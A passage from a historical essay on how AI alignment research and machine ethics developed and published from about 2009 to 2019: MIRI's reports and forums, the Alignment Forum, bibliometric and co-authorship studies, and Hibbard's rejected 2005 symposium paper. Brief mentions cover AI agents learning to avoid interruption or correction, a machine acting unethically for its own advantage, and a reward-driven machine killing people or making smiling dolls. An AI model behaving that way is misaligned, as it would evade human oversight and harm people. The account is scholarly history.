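Blog posts also seem to have reached more people. "When Will AI Be Created?", a 2013 post, had about 15,500 unique page views by February 2014. The page for Yudkowsky's report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" had about 3,500. These figures leave out downloads of the report itself, so the real gap may have been smaller.

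With the four journal papers, MIRI had begun to fill the gap that Muehlhauser described in 2011. He and Bostrom published one of them, "Why We Need Friendly AI", in *Think* in early 2014. Two of the others also had authors from FHI.

In 2014 MIRI released 14 technical papers and reports, including its research agenda. It also published five papers on strategy and 54 interviews, according to MIRI's *2014 review* (2015). FHI counted more than 20 publications and policy reports for that year, along with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a much larger audience. MIRI staff had spent over 100 hours commenting on drafts of the book.

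Some reports later appeared in other venues. "The Value Learning Problem", by Nate Soares, is about how a machine could learn human values that nobody can write down in full. MIRI issued it as a report in 2015. Soares presented it in 2016 at a workshop on ethics for AI at IJCAI, one of the main AI conferences, and in 2018 it became a chapter in the book *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security*. MIRI also had two papers in the proceedings of the 2015 conference on artificial general intelligence, one of which had started as a technical report.

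Other results appeared later or not at all. MIRI published some of its 2015 results only in 2016, and others were still unpublished when it released *2015 in review* (2016). A list of its reports and papers therefore understates what its researchers knew at the time.

### MIRI's research forum

MIRI opened its own forum partly so that researchers could share results sooner. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, explained in the forum's first post, *Welcome!*, that some findings were easy to write up but needed too much background to make sense as separate reports. Forum readers would already know that background. Fallenstein planned four posts for the first two weeks, including one on flaws in a method for making an AI indifferent to whether people change its goals.

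At first anyone could read the forum, but only people with an invitation could write there. In March 2015 MIRI announced it to the public as the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (*Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). Many of its early users came from the closed decision theory list or had written about the subject on LessWrong (LaVictoire, *Welcome, new contributors!*, 2015), so the forum made part of a private discussion public.

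MIRI had another reason for leaving LessWrong. According to *New forum for MIRI research*, academics it sent there to read about decision theory wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. The new forum was much narrower and mainly covered the subjects on MIRI's agenda, including "corrigibility", which concerns machines that do not resist correction by their developers. General philosophy of mind, non-technical philosophy and general advances in machine learning were off topic.

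Some LessWrong readers objected to the last of these exclusions. One feared that it would put off machine learning researchers who cared about safety. Another wanted MIRI to start with practical cases, such as an advertising system that shows whisky adverts to alcoholics. A researcher who worked for MIRI replied that posts about whether deep learning could learn human values would be welcome, but posts about how well it did on standard tasks would not. The forum's scope therefore left room for some machine learning work, but the site was not an obvious place for machine learning researchers to post.

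### 2016 to 2019: Berkeley, the companies and conference papers

By 2015 there was also money to bring academics into the field. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, offered $6 million in grants for research on how to make AI beneficial and avoid its hazards. The call was open to projects in computer science, machine learning, law, economics and ethics, and a first proposal needed only 300 to 1,000 words. Hibbard (2015), whose paper the organisers of the 2005 machine ethics symposium had rejected, forwarded the announcement to a mailing list in *Request for proposals*.

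In 2016 Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, where alignment researchers had access to the university's students and computer scientists. According to Transformer, Russell and Bostrom were among the few established academics who brought alignment to machine learning researchers' attention.

Other researchers worked at OpenAI and Google-owned DeepMind. Both companies developed advanced AI systems and employed people to study the systems' safety. Transformer reports that companies such as DeepMind could offer more resources, research time and prestige than universities. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled that it still had room in those years for research without an obvious commercial use.

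By the end of the decade these newer groups were among the largest producers of formal papers. Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, name two university centres, CHAI and FHI, and two AI developers, DeepMind and OpenAI, as the largest contributors to technical safety research. MIRI, which had done much to establish the subject, is not on the list. By 2020 it did not publish its research by default.

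Researchers at the new centres could use the normal venues of computer science. Orseau and FHI's Armstrong published "Safely Interruptible Agents" at the peer-reviewed Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2016. The paper is about how to prevent learning systems that people may need to stop from learning to avoid or seek such interruptions. Others posted papers on the preprint server arXiv, as Yudkowsky and Soares did in 2017 with "Functional Decision Theory". Machine learning researchers already used arXiv regularly, so they could more easily come across a preprint there than a report on MIRI's website.

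Conference papers had become a substantial part of the literature by 2019. Riedel and Deibel counted 73 formal technical papers from safety organisations that year and 50 in 2020, and wrote that most of the drop was in conference papers. If they were referring to the papers in this count, at least twelve of the 73 were conference papers. They do not name the conferences when discussing the drop, so the figure does not show how many papers appeared at the leading machine learning conferences.

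As more alignment researchers worked on machine learning, it became harder to tell their papers from other research on reliable AI. An example is verification, which aims to prove that a neural network will behave correctly for a whole range of inputs. A researcher who commented on the bibliography in 2020 pointed out that two groups had written early papers on the subject and that many academics were now building on them. He thought such papers should count as safety research. Riedel was inclined to leave most of them out because he thought people would have written them even without any concern about very advanced AI.

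### The AI Alignment Forum

The LessWrong team announced a test version of a new forum on 10 July 2018 and launched it as the AI Alignment Forum on 29 October, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's article on it, by Pablo and other contributors. It replaced MIRI's research forum. Habryka (2018) explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the team copied the old posts to the new site and redirected their addresses, so existing links continued to work.

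The new forum was for alignment researchers of all kinds. Its developers planned to appoint moderators from CHAI, DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, who could invite members. They also asked the people invited to the test version how much of each kind of research they wanted to read, on a scale from 1 (one post a year) to 5 (a third of all posts). The 34 replies averaged 4.4 for new theoretical research of the kind done at MIRI or CHAI and 4.2 for machine learning research of the kind done at OpenAI or DeepMind. Three years earlier, MIRI's forum had treated general machine learning as off topic. The survey asked about machine learning research on alignment, not machine learning in general, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that the audience had broadened.

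The forum opened with several introductory series of posts. The first was "Embedded Agency", by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, about agents that are part of the world they reason about. Rohin Shah of CHAI wrote and compiled another, on how machines could learn human values. The forum published about one post a day from the series for several weeks. Nobody outside the forum reviewed the posts before publication, but MIRI listed "Embedded Agency" among the recent papers on its home page, next to "Logical Induction".

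The forum grew quickly. In just under three years, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, although these totals include nearly two years of activity after 2019.

### How forum readers assessed a post

A forum post became public before anyone assessed it. On LessWrong, readers then voted on it, which gave it a score called karma. They could also comment, and the author could reply or correct the post. A high score showed that many readers valued a post, but not why, or whether any of them had checked its argument. A good comment could show this, because other readers could see the objection and judge the author's reply.

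MIRI's forum had stricter rules for newcomers. Non-members could submit links to things they had written elsewhere, which only members could see at first. Once one member had "liked" a link, other members could reply to it, and after a second like it became visible to everyone. Newcomers who submitted good work could receive permission to post directly. The organisers modelled this system on MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer research questions.

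The Alignment Forum still allowed only members to post directly, and it had between 50 and 100 of them at launch. But every post and comment also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could respond. Members could promote a LessWrong post or comment to the Alignment Forum if they thought it was good enough.

LessWrong showed a main score that combined votes from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and a second score from the Alignment Forum alone, so newcomers could see what specialists thought of a post as well as how popular it was. If Alignment Forum members often promoted someone's work and gave it enough karma, the software recommended that person to the moderators for membership.

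The Alignment Forum's moderators assessed people for membership, and members could then publish posts without the review that journals require for each paper. Other researchers judged the posts afterwards. Non-members could publish on LessWrong, but they needed a member to promote their work to the Forum.

Nobody on a forum had to make sure that a post was read carefully, so feedback depended on whether someone with the right knowledge took the time to respond. One early user of MIRI's forum warned others not to be discouraged if a mathematical post received no replies, because such posts took a long time to read and understand.

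Membership also depended heavily on trust. Transformer notes that the forum's moderators do not consider professional alignment work enough to qualify. One user later worried that the forum could look like an "old boys' club". Others valued the restriction because researchers could expect a high standard of discussion.

Alignment researchers had no peer-reviewed journal of their own at the end of 2019, and the organisers of *An Alignment Journal* have only recently begun to prepare one.

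### Counting alignment papers

Riedel and Deibel made the most systematic attempt to list alignment research from the end of this period. They wanted to help donors compare organisations and to give future reviewers a starting point. They covered research on the safety of "transformative" AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally.

To be included, a work had to be motivated by this subject, contribute something of substance to it, and be written for other researchers. It also had to meet a low standard of seriousness, which any paper accepted by arXiv would pass, but it did not need peer review. These rules usually excluded papers on the safety of self-driving cars and included papers on the foundations of decision theory for very advanced AI. Most machine ethics papers would probably not qualify.

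The database is close to complete only for formally written items from 2016 to 2020 by 17 organisations with at least some focus on safety, including MIRI, FHI, CHAI, DeepMind and OpenAI. These about 360 items include journal articles, conference papers, books, theses and reports, as well as preprints that may never have been submitted to a reviewed venue. They also cover subjects such as forecasting and policy alongside technical research, so the total is not a count of peer-reviewed papers on alignment.

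Riedel and Deibel also give separate figures for technical research:

| Technical research in the database | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 |
| Total with web content included | 125 | 161 |

They do not say whether the last row adds web content to the first row or the second, so the web content for 2019 could be either 52 or 33 items. Between a quarter and two fifths of the technical works they recorded that year would then have appeared only on the web.

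The real share was probably much higher, because Riedel and Deibel included a blog or forum post only if they thought it was well known in the community, and they call their selection of posts "very haphazard". One of them wrote in a comment that the database contains 358 web items for all years. These include 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the Effective Altruism Forum. The Alignment Forum alone received about 2,000 posts in its first three years, so the database can contain only a small fraction of them. But many posts were much shorter than a paper, so a complete count would also be misleading.

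The figures for formal papers are more reliable, but they favour authors with links to the chosen organisations. The researcher who raised the question of verification pointed out that the database included AugMix, a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and others, some of whom worked at DeepMind. It left out another 2019 paper with Hendrycks as first author, which had been cited four times as often. Riedel agreed that the method was unfair to researchers without such links. He added the missing paper but expected to remove it later because he thought its subject was too close to ordinary machine learning.

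The dates can also mislead, because Riedel and Deibel replaced a preprint's original date with its publication date once it appeared in a journal. "Cheating Death in Damascus" therefore counts as a 2020 work, not a 2017 one. The count for 2019 can shrink in later editions for the same reason.

Even with these limits, the 73 formal papers from 2019 suggest how large alignment research had become. Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey of machine ethics includes 49 papers from 1994 to 2018, though it covers only work on implementation.

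The database is much less useful for the years before 2016, when alignment researchers relied most on their own reports and websites. Riedel and Deibel did not try to cover those years fully, because organisations often had incomplete records of their older work. MIRI's yearly reviews are a better guide to its own publications from that period, but they do not cover the many people who wrote about alignment on LessWrong or private mailing lists.

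## How far apart the two literatures were

The two literatures were far apart, but a few papers connected them. From 2009, some alignment researchers wrote about machine ethics, cited its main works and published where machine ethicists could find their work. Machine ethicists who cited alignment work are harder to find. Nobody seems to have counted the pre-2020 citations between the two fields, so the evidence comes from individual papers, a few reference lists and studies of later years.

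### Alignment papers in academic venues

The proceedings of the Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference, held at the University of Tokyo in October 2009, contain a three-page paper by three visiting fellows of the Singularity Institute. In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) asked machine ethicists to consider machines far more capable than people. They listed four assumptions they thought machine ethicists often made, such as that people will be able to supervise each step of a machine's development. They cited work on machine or robot ethics for three of the four, using a research plan by Veruggio for one and Wallach, Allen and Smit's article in *AI & Society* for two. They cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk in reply to three of the four.

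The same proceedings contain another three-page paper by the trio, "Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence". A year later Joshua Fox and Shulman published a paper in the proceedings of the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy. Machine ethicists also followed conferences of this kind. The Andersons' 2007 article in *AI Magazine* cites two talks from such conferences, one by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the other by Eric Dietrich.

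Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" appeared in 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, where the Andersons had published their report on the 2005 symposium. Bostrom's paper was part of a special issue on the theory and philosophy of AI, edited by Vincent Müller. He thanked three anonymous referees and Muehlhauser, by then head of the Singularity Institute. In his notes he cites papers by Shulman and de Blanc, who both had links to the institute.

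The longest discussion of machine ethics by alignment researchers in these years was a chapter by Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*. It went through both kinds of venue before it came out. In November 2011, Muehlhauser and Helm published an abstract, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics*, on the book's blog. Muehlhauser then asked LessWrong's readers for comments in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, and at the end of March 2012 he replaced the draft with a preprint. One of the book's four editors was Moor, the philosopher who distinguished implicit from explicit ethical agents. In the final version, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Muehlhauser and Helm thank several people from the Singularity Institute's circle as well as anonymous reviewers.

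Their reference list also points to an earlier venue that published work on both subjects. Bostrom's 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI appeared in a volume edited by Iva Smit and George Lasker. Smit later wrote several of the best-known machine ethics papers with Wallach and Allen. An earlier volume by the same editors contains a paper by Bernd Carsten Stahl on whether a computer can follow Kant's categorical imperative, a typical machine ethics question. Both volumes appeared before either subject had a community of any size.

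A few more alignment papers appeared in similar venues after 2012. The table leaves out papers from conferences on artificial general intelligence because machine ethicists seldom published there.

| Year | Work | Institute | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | "Machine Ethics and Superintelligence"; "Which Consequentialism?" (Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton) | Singularity Institute | Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference |
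| 2010 | "Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence" (Fox and Shulman) | Singularity Institute (Shulman) | European Conference on Computing and Philosophy |
| 2012 | "The Superintelligent Will" (Bostrom) | FHI | *Minds and Machines* |
| 2012 | "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (Muehlhauser and Helm) | Singularity Institute | *Singularity Hypotheses*, an edited book |
| 2015 | "Racing to the Precipice" | FHI | *AI & Society* |
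| 2016 | "The Value Learning Problem" (Soares) | MIRI | IJCAI workshop on ethics for AI |

The list is probably incomplete, but it is short for a period in which MIRI alone released 14 technical papers and reports in a single year. A small group wrote the five papers in the first four rows, and Shulman is an author of three of them. Machine ethicists also may not have read the papers that appeared in shared venues. "Racing to the Precipice" is about competition between teams that build AI, and an *AI & Society* subscriber interested in moral reasoning could easily have skipped it.

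### A small citation check

Reference lists give a better idea of what researchers had read. The table below compares those of the Andersons' 2007 article in *AI Magazine*, the 2009 conference paper, and Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. A work counts as machine ethics if it is about giving machines or robots ethical behaviour, and as alignment if at least one author worked for, or was closely associated with, the Singularity Institute or FHI. The second rule is generous, since it includes Bostrom's paper on ethics in an infinite universe.

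| Reference list | All entries | Machine ethics | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Anderson, 2007 | 37 | 13 | 0 |
| Shulman and colleagues, 2009 | 19 | 6 | 2 |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012 | 186 | 17 | 18 |

The two alignment papers contain 23 citations of machine ethics, and the machine ethics article contains no citations of alignment. This sample is small and hand-picked, so it can only illustrate the pattern. Both alignment papers have "machine ethics" in their titles, so they were bound to cite the field more often than most alignment work did. MIRI's researchers had much less reason to cite it in their reports on logic and decision theory. A single article also cannot represent all of machine ethics, even one whose authors had organised the field's first symposium.

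The Andersons also had little alignment work to cite by 2007. Of the 18 alignment works that Muehlhauser and Helm cite, only five existed by then, and the Singularity Institute had published two of those itself. By 2012 there was more, and it was easier to find because 12 of the 18 had appeared, or were about to appear, in journals, books or conference proceedings. Articles from after 2012 would be a fairer test of whether machine ethicists ignored alignment.

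Some of the counts depend on judgement. Muehlhauser and Helm also cite two articles by Roger Clarke on Asimov's laws of robotics, and a chapter on self-improving machines by the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall. Counting these three as machine ethics would raise their total from 17 to 20. A collection and a paper inside it count as two entries, because the reference list has them separately.

Of the 186 entries in the bibliography, 17 are works on machine ethics and 18 are works on alignment, so the paper cites machine ethics about as often as it cites its authors' own colleagues. Most of the other 151 entries are works of moral philosophy, psychology and neuroscience, cited to argue that human values are complicated.

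Muehlhauser and Helm also drew on the work they cited. They took the division between top-down and bottom-up methods from Wallach, Allen and Smit. They discussed four attempts to teach a machine ethics from examples, including Guarini's neural network and McLaren's case-based programs. When they rejected a proposal for a Kantian machine, they cited three machine ethicists who had already criticised the idea. They disagreed with most of the field's proposals but described its literature in a way a machine ethicist would have recognised.

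They drew mostly on one part of that literature. Ten of the 17 entries come from three collections that the Andersons edited: the 2005 symposium papers, the 2006 special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and the 2011 book. Shulman and colleagues wrote a short paper but drew on a wider range. Their six entries come from six venues, three of which specialise in robots.

Eight of the Andersons' 37 references also appear in Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. Six of these are about machine ethics. The other two are Dennett's talk and "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a *Wired* magazine essay in which the computer scientist Bill Joy argued for giving up dangerous technologies. Both pairs of authors quote Dennett's remark that AI "makes philosophy honest". They shared some background, although only Muehlhauser and Helm had read work by the other pair's colleagues.

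### What machine ethicists cited

The Andersons discussed some of the worries behind alignment research. They considered a machine that starts out behaving well and later acts unethically for its own advantage, and they asked whether society should stop the development of autonomous machines. They cited Joy's essay, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* and the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* on the danger, and Dietrich's talk and a story by Isaac Asimov on the hope that machines might behave better than people. They did not cite Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which discusses the same worries at length and had been online for six years by then.

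Their 2011 book came closer to the subject by including Hall's chapter, "Ethics for Self-Improving Machines". *Minds and Machines* had already published his analysis of self-improving AI in 2007. These publications show that editors and reviewers in this part of academia were willing to accept the topic. They are weaker evidence of contact between the two communities, because Muehlhauser and Helm cite Hall mainly to disagree with his suggestion that machines might turn out more moral than people. Hall had given the link between low IQ and crime in humans as partial evidence for it.

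Some machine ethicists did notice alignment work later in the period. Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey included 49 papers, one of them by Armstrong of FHI. That count is consistent with little contact between the fields, but it could also mean that they produced different kinds of work. The survey covered only implementations, so most alignment papers would not have qualified, however well Tolmeijer and colleagues knew them.

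Alignment researchers therefore seem to have given machine ethics more attention than they received from it, at least between 2009 and 2012. They also had more reason to, because machine ethics already had a name, a symposium volume and a special issue when they began to write for academics, and authors entering a discussion usually have to cite the people already in it.

### A later study of who works with whom

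The largest measurement of a similar divide covers 2020 to 2025. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences: four on machine learning and AI in general, five on language processing, and three on ethics or on security and trust. They reported that 83.1% of collaborations were within the same camp. Their article was published in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

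To find the papers, they first drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "corrigibility", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "deepfakes". Filtering by these keywords reduced 102,329 papers to 11,831, but still let in many irrelevant ones. In a test on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the safety keywords found about 91% of the safety papers but also picked out 41% of the unsuitable ones. For ethics, the figures were 80% and 56%. They therefore had a language model read the remaining titles and abstracts and reject papers whose main topic was something else. On samples that two people also checked, the model agreed with each of them more than 90% of the time.

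The keywords then determined each paper's position:

score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

A paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are about safety rather than ethics, so a paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. There were 2,874 pure safety papers (a score of 1), 2,959 pure ethics papers (a score of 0) and only 609 mixed papers (anything in between). Each author also has a score, calculated the same way from all their papers together.

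Roytburg and Miller linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out people with only one paper in the collection, which reduced 20,690 authors to 4,564. Of all the collaborations, 83.1% were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Of those that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and of those that involved an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher. When they linked papers that shared an author instead, the overall share of links within a group fell to 71.2%, because one person who works on both subjects can connect many papers.

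It is unclear what happened to the mixed authors, who make up 51% of the 4,564. The three percentages fit together only if there are two groups. For every collaboration between the groups, a rate of 73.5% implies 2.77 among safety researchers, and a rate of 68.2% implies 2.14 among ethics researchers. The overall share is then:

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This leaves no room for a third group. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side, though they do not explain how. If they had dropped every mixed author, there would have been no collaborations between the groups, because someone with only pure safety papers and someone with only pure ethics papers could never have written a paper together.

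The scores can also make co-authors look more alike than they are, because a paper that two people write together counts towards both their scores and pushes them towards the same group. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, and found that 83.1% was far higher than chance would produce. But shuffling breaks the connection between co-authors' scores, so the comparison does not correct for this effect. The divide may well be real, but 83.1% probably overstates it.

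Their other results suggest a milder separation. Chains of up to five co-authorship steps connected 16.9% of mixed pairs (one safety researcher and one ethics researcher), compared with 21.5% in a network with random labels. They connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, a lower share than for mixed pairs. Within seven steps, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs within a group was one percentage point and not statistically significant.

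Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two groups, but most of this concentration comes from the structure of the whole network, in which a few people with many co-authors connect everyone else. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics, compared with 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were random.

### Why the later figures do not apply to machine ethics

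These percentages can't be applied to the years before 2020. Roytburg and Miller chose conferences that are central to AI research now, and say they left out the earlier work that shaped the two communities. They also excluded journals, preprints and companies' technical reports, so applying the same method to 2005–2019 would miss most of both literatures.

Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citation because it shows that people worked together, whereas a citation can mean many things, including disagreement. The choice greatly affects how Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter is counted. In a co-authorship network, it would link two employees of the same institute and count as complete separation from machine ethics, but in a citation count it provides 17 links to the field.

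The comparison group is different too, because "machine ethics" is only one of the 102 ethics keywords, alongside terms such as "facial recognition", "hate speech" and "copyright". A paper on how to program a robot with moral rules would count as ethics but belong to a small minority, since most of the ethics group studied the social harms of AI. These researchers have argued publicly with AI safety researchers over whether attention to distant risks distracts from present harms. There is little sign of a similar dispute between machine ethicists and alignment researchers before 2020.

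In another recent study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 papers on AI ethics with 1,780 on AI safety, but they had to collect the two sets differently. The ethics papers came from two conferences that began in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety, so they extended an earlier collection with papers from 35 organisations, including MIRI and FHI, and from individual researchers. They left out blog posts, which usually lack the information this kind of analysis needs.

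Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the papers' titles and abstracts, not their authors or references. They found that ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and safety papers more with risks from what AI systems may become able to do. But both sets of papers were concerned with transparency, reproducible research and weak governance. Two literatures can therefore share problems even when their authors rarely work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in this position may rediscover each other's ideas without citing them.

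Only Vishwanath and Slavkovik compare machine ethics itself with alignment, and they don't count papers. In 2025 they still called the two "disparate research fields" that intersect in places. They place the overlap in machine learning, where some researchers now train systems to make ethical choices. One of their examples is Delphi, a model that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States and could belong to either field. This overlap was much smaller before 2019 because few machine ethicists built systems that relied purely on learning.

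## The view that reviewers and academic status kept alignment out

One explanation for the gap is that academics turned alignment researchers away. Many of these researchers had no university post and few publications, so editors and reviewers had little reason to trust them. Their claims about machines far more intelligent than people could also sound like science fiction. A rejected author could still post the paper on a website or forum, but few machine ethicists would find it there, and the author would submit the next paper with no better publication record.

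Two facts fit this explanation. By 2011 the Singularity Institute had published nothing in an established peer-reviewed journal, and only three of the 35 people at MIRI's early workshops held a university post at assistant professor level or above. But both facts would also be true if alignment researchers had rarely submitted anything. The explanation needs evidence that they sent papers to venues machine ethicists read, that these venues rejected them unusually often, and that the reason was the researchers' standing or their subject. Only one such submission is documented in detail.

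### Hibbard's paper for the 2005 symposium

In 2005 Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted a paper to the AAAI symposium on machine ethics. He had a doctorate in computer science and worked at the university's Space Science and Engineering Center. He was the main author of three data visualisation systems, according to *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015).

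Hibbard had already published on AI. SSEC's publication list for his project includes a 2002 book, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, and a conference paper from the same year on the ethical design of such machines. In 2004, only a year earlier, another AAAI fall symposium, on human-level intelligence, had accepted his paper on reinforcement learning.

In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that people are roughly equal in intelligence, and that this has helped them move towards a social contract in which everyone has the same rights and duties. Machines much more intelligent than people would end this equality, and a small group could use them to rule everyone else. But people can design the motives of machines, unlike their own motives, which evolution gave them.

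Hibbard proposed that the machines should learn from rewards based on the long-term happiness of all humans. They would weight distant rewards heavily, so that they did not pander to immediate pleasures, and, following the philosopher John Rawls, would try hardest to help the least happy. Hibbard saw that such a machine might kill people it could not make happy, so he suggested that it keep counting the dead as maximally unhappy. Killing someone could then never improve its results.

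Critics in online discussions had objected that a machine rewarded for expressions of happiness might make huge numbers of smiling dolls. Hibbard thought this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would be better than we are at recognising people. His reply is incomplete, since a machine could tell dolls from people and still make dolls if its reward counted them. The exchange is about the typical alignment problem of how to specify a goal so that a capable machine does what people meant.

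Hibbard mainly argued for a broad public movement to regulate the design of intelligent machines, supported by international treaties. He expected machines eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people. He also discussed US Social Security, intelligent weapons, and people who might one day transfer their minds to computers. Only one of the eight sections between his introduction and conclusion was mainly about the values a machine should have. The symposium's organisers wanted to discuss how to add ethics to machines, so a large part of the paper was only marginally relevant to their subject.

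### The reviewer's objections

The organisers rejected the paper but invited Hibbard to present a poster and a short abstract. He put one reviewer's comments online with his replies. The reviewer thought Hibbard had tried to summarise too much in too little space, and that his background sections on mind and ethics contained many errors or oversimplifications. Hibbard answered that the reviewer had given no examples of errors in those sections, and that authors in such a new field had to explain their assumptions.

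The reviewer also objected to particular claims. Hibbard posted a revised version dated July 2005, which shows how he dealt with them:

| Claim in the paper | Reviewer's objection | Hibbard's reply | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is the ultimate source of power | Surely false | Humans rule the world because they are more intelligent than other species | Adds this argument |
| Society has a long-term trend towards equality | Surely false, and he also calls people self-interested | Most places have ended slavery, and democracies have replaced monarchies | Adds these examples |
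| People are roughly equal in intelligence | Questionable | Differences between people are small compared with what machines will reach | Adds this comparison |
| Machines will participate in society but serve human happiness | Close to a contradiction | They can participate by talking to people without being their equals | Adds that they will participate by talking |
| A political process must settle machine values | Few ethicists would settle disputes by a vote | Democracies settle important ethical questions politically, with advice from ethicists | Adds a reason why politics decides such questions |
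| Intelligent machines will value everyone's happiness | Why would they? | This is how people ought to design them, not a prediction | Keeps the wording |
| There is broad consensus on regulating dangerous machines such as automatic weapons | The gun lobby is blocking such regulation | US law already restricts automatic weapons heavily | Keeps the wording |

Some of the objections were weak. For example, just before the sentence about valuing everyone's happiness, Hibbard had written several times about what the machines' values *should* be. But the reviewer had also found several places where Hibbard needed to say more. Although he complained of a "poor reviewing process", he answered five of the seven objections by adding an argument or an explanation to the paper.

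These objections are poor evidence that reviewers disliked the subject itself. They read like criticism of a broad and sometimes careless political essay. The reviewer did reject Hibbard's premise that intelligence is the source of power, which is an important part of the case for worrying about superintelligent machines. But the reviewer did not call superintelligence impossible or too speculative for a symposium, or question Hibbard's qualifications.

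The review may also have been rushed. Another symposium in the same AAAI series set its deadline for 6 May 2005 and promised decisions by 31 May. If the machine ethics organisers had a similar timetable, their reviewers had less than four weeks to read the papers.

### His complaints about the symposium

In December 2005, after the symposium, Hibbard published *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, which criticised both the review and the symposium's proceedings. He rightly complained that the proceedings contained nothing on reinforcement learning. He argued that an intelligent machine learns a model of the world from experience, and that this model could override ethical rules written in logic. A programmer would therefore have to build ethics into the rewards from which the machine learns.

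Hibbard also complained that the symposium had no serious discussion of the social effects of intelligent machines, such as nearly total unemployment. He acknowledged as a partial exception that the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord had discussed Bill Joy's essay on the dangers of new technology, but Bringsjord did so only to argue against it, and he doubted that intelligent machines were possible. AAAI's contents list supports Hibbard's complaint, as far as titles can. It includes papers on social robots and on the legal status of machines, but no title mentions employment or political power.

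Hibbard knew of another rejected paper on these social questions, by "a well-known writer on AI ethics". He named neither the writer nor the paper, so it is unclear whether the writer worked on alignment. The two rejections could suggest that the organisers were not interested in these questions, but both papers could also have been weak or outside the symposium's scope.

All of this comes from the rejected author, and the organisers may have had reasons he did not know about. The case also fits the explanation badly. Hibbard had a doctorate, a university post and an academic book. He did not belong to the Singularity Institute, whose plans for Friendly AI he had criticised in 2003, and he became a research associate of MIRI only in 2012. The poster the organisers offered him would have let him discuss his ideas with the people he wanted to reach. A poster could also lead to a publication,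 as Davenport's did after the 2012 congress in Birmingham.

The rejection may still have influenced where he published next. Of the 16 works by him that SSEC lists from 2008 to 2015, ten appeared at conferences on artificial general intelligence, at one of their workshops or in the field's journal. Only one appeared at a meeting on AI and ethics. But the conferences on artificial general intelligence began in 2008 and suited his work, so he might have chosen them anyway.

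Hibbard's case is known partly because he was unusually open about rejection. *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, an online list of his writings, includes several letters and articles that newspapers did not print, and a paper that a workshop on the future of AI rejected in 2009. The workshop was part of that year's conference on artificial general intelligence, where speculation about advanced AI was normal. Other authors may have had papers rejected without telling anyone.

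### Seven philosophy journals

Stuart Armstrong of FHI described a longer series of rejections in a discussion on LessWrong. He had sent a paper on anthropic decision theory to seven journals, one after another: *Philosophical Quarterly*, *Philosophical Review*, *Mind*, *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Harvard Review of Philosophy*. Some rejected it outright. Others asked for changes, and he rewrote it, but they eventually rejected it too.

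Anthropic reasoning is about what people can conclude from the fact that they exist, or that they exist at a particular time, when there could be other people or moments just like theirs. A standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Philosophers disagree about whether, on waking, she should think the probability of tails is 1/2 or 2/3.

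Armstrong asked what someone in this position should do, instead of what she should believe. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can pay a price *p* for a ticket worth 1 if the coin landed tails. She cannot tell one waking from another, so she will make the same choice every time. If she cares about her total winnings, buying tickets gives her an expected gain of:

½ × (−*p*) + ½ × 2(1 − *p*) = 1 − 3*p*/2

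She should therefore buy if the price is below 2/3. If she cares about her average winnings per waking, the expected gain is:

½ × (−*p*) + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½ − *p*

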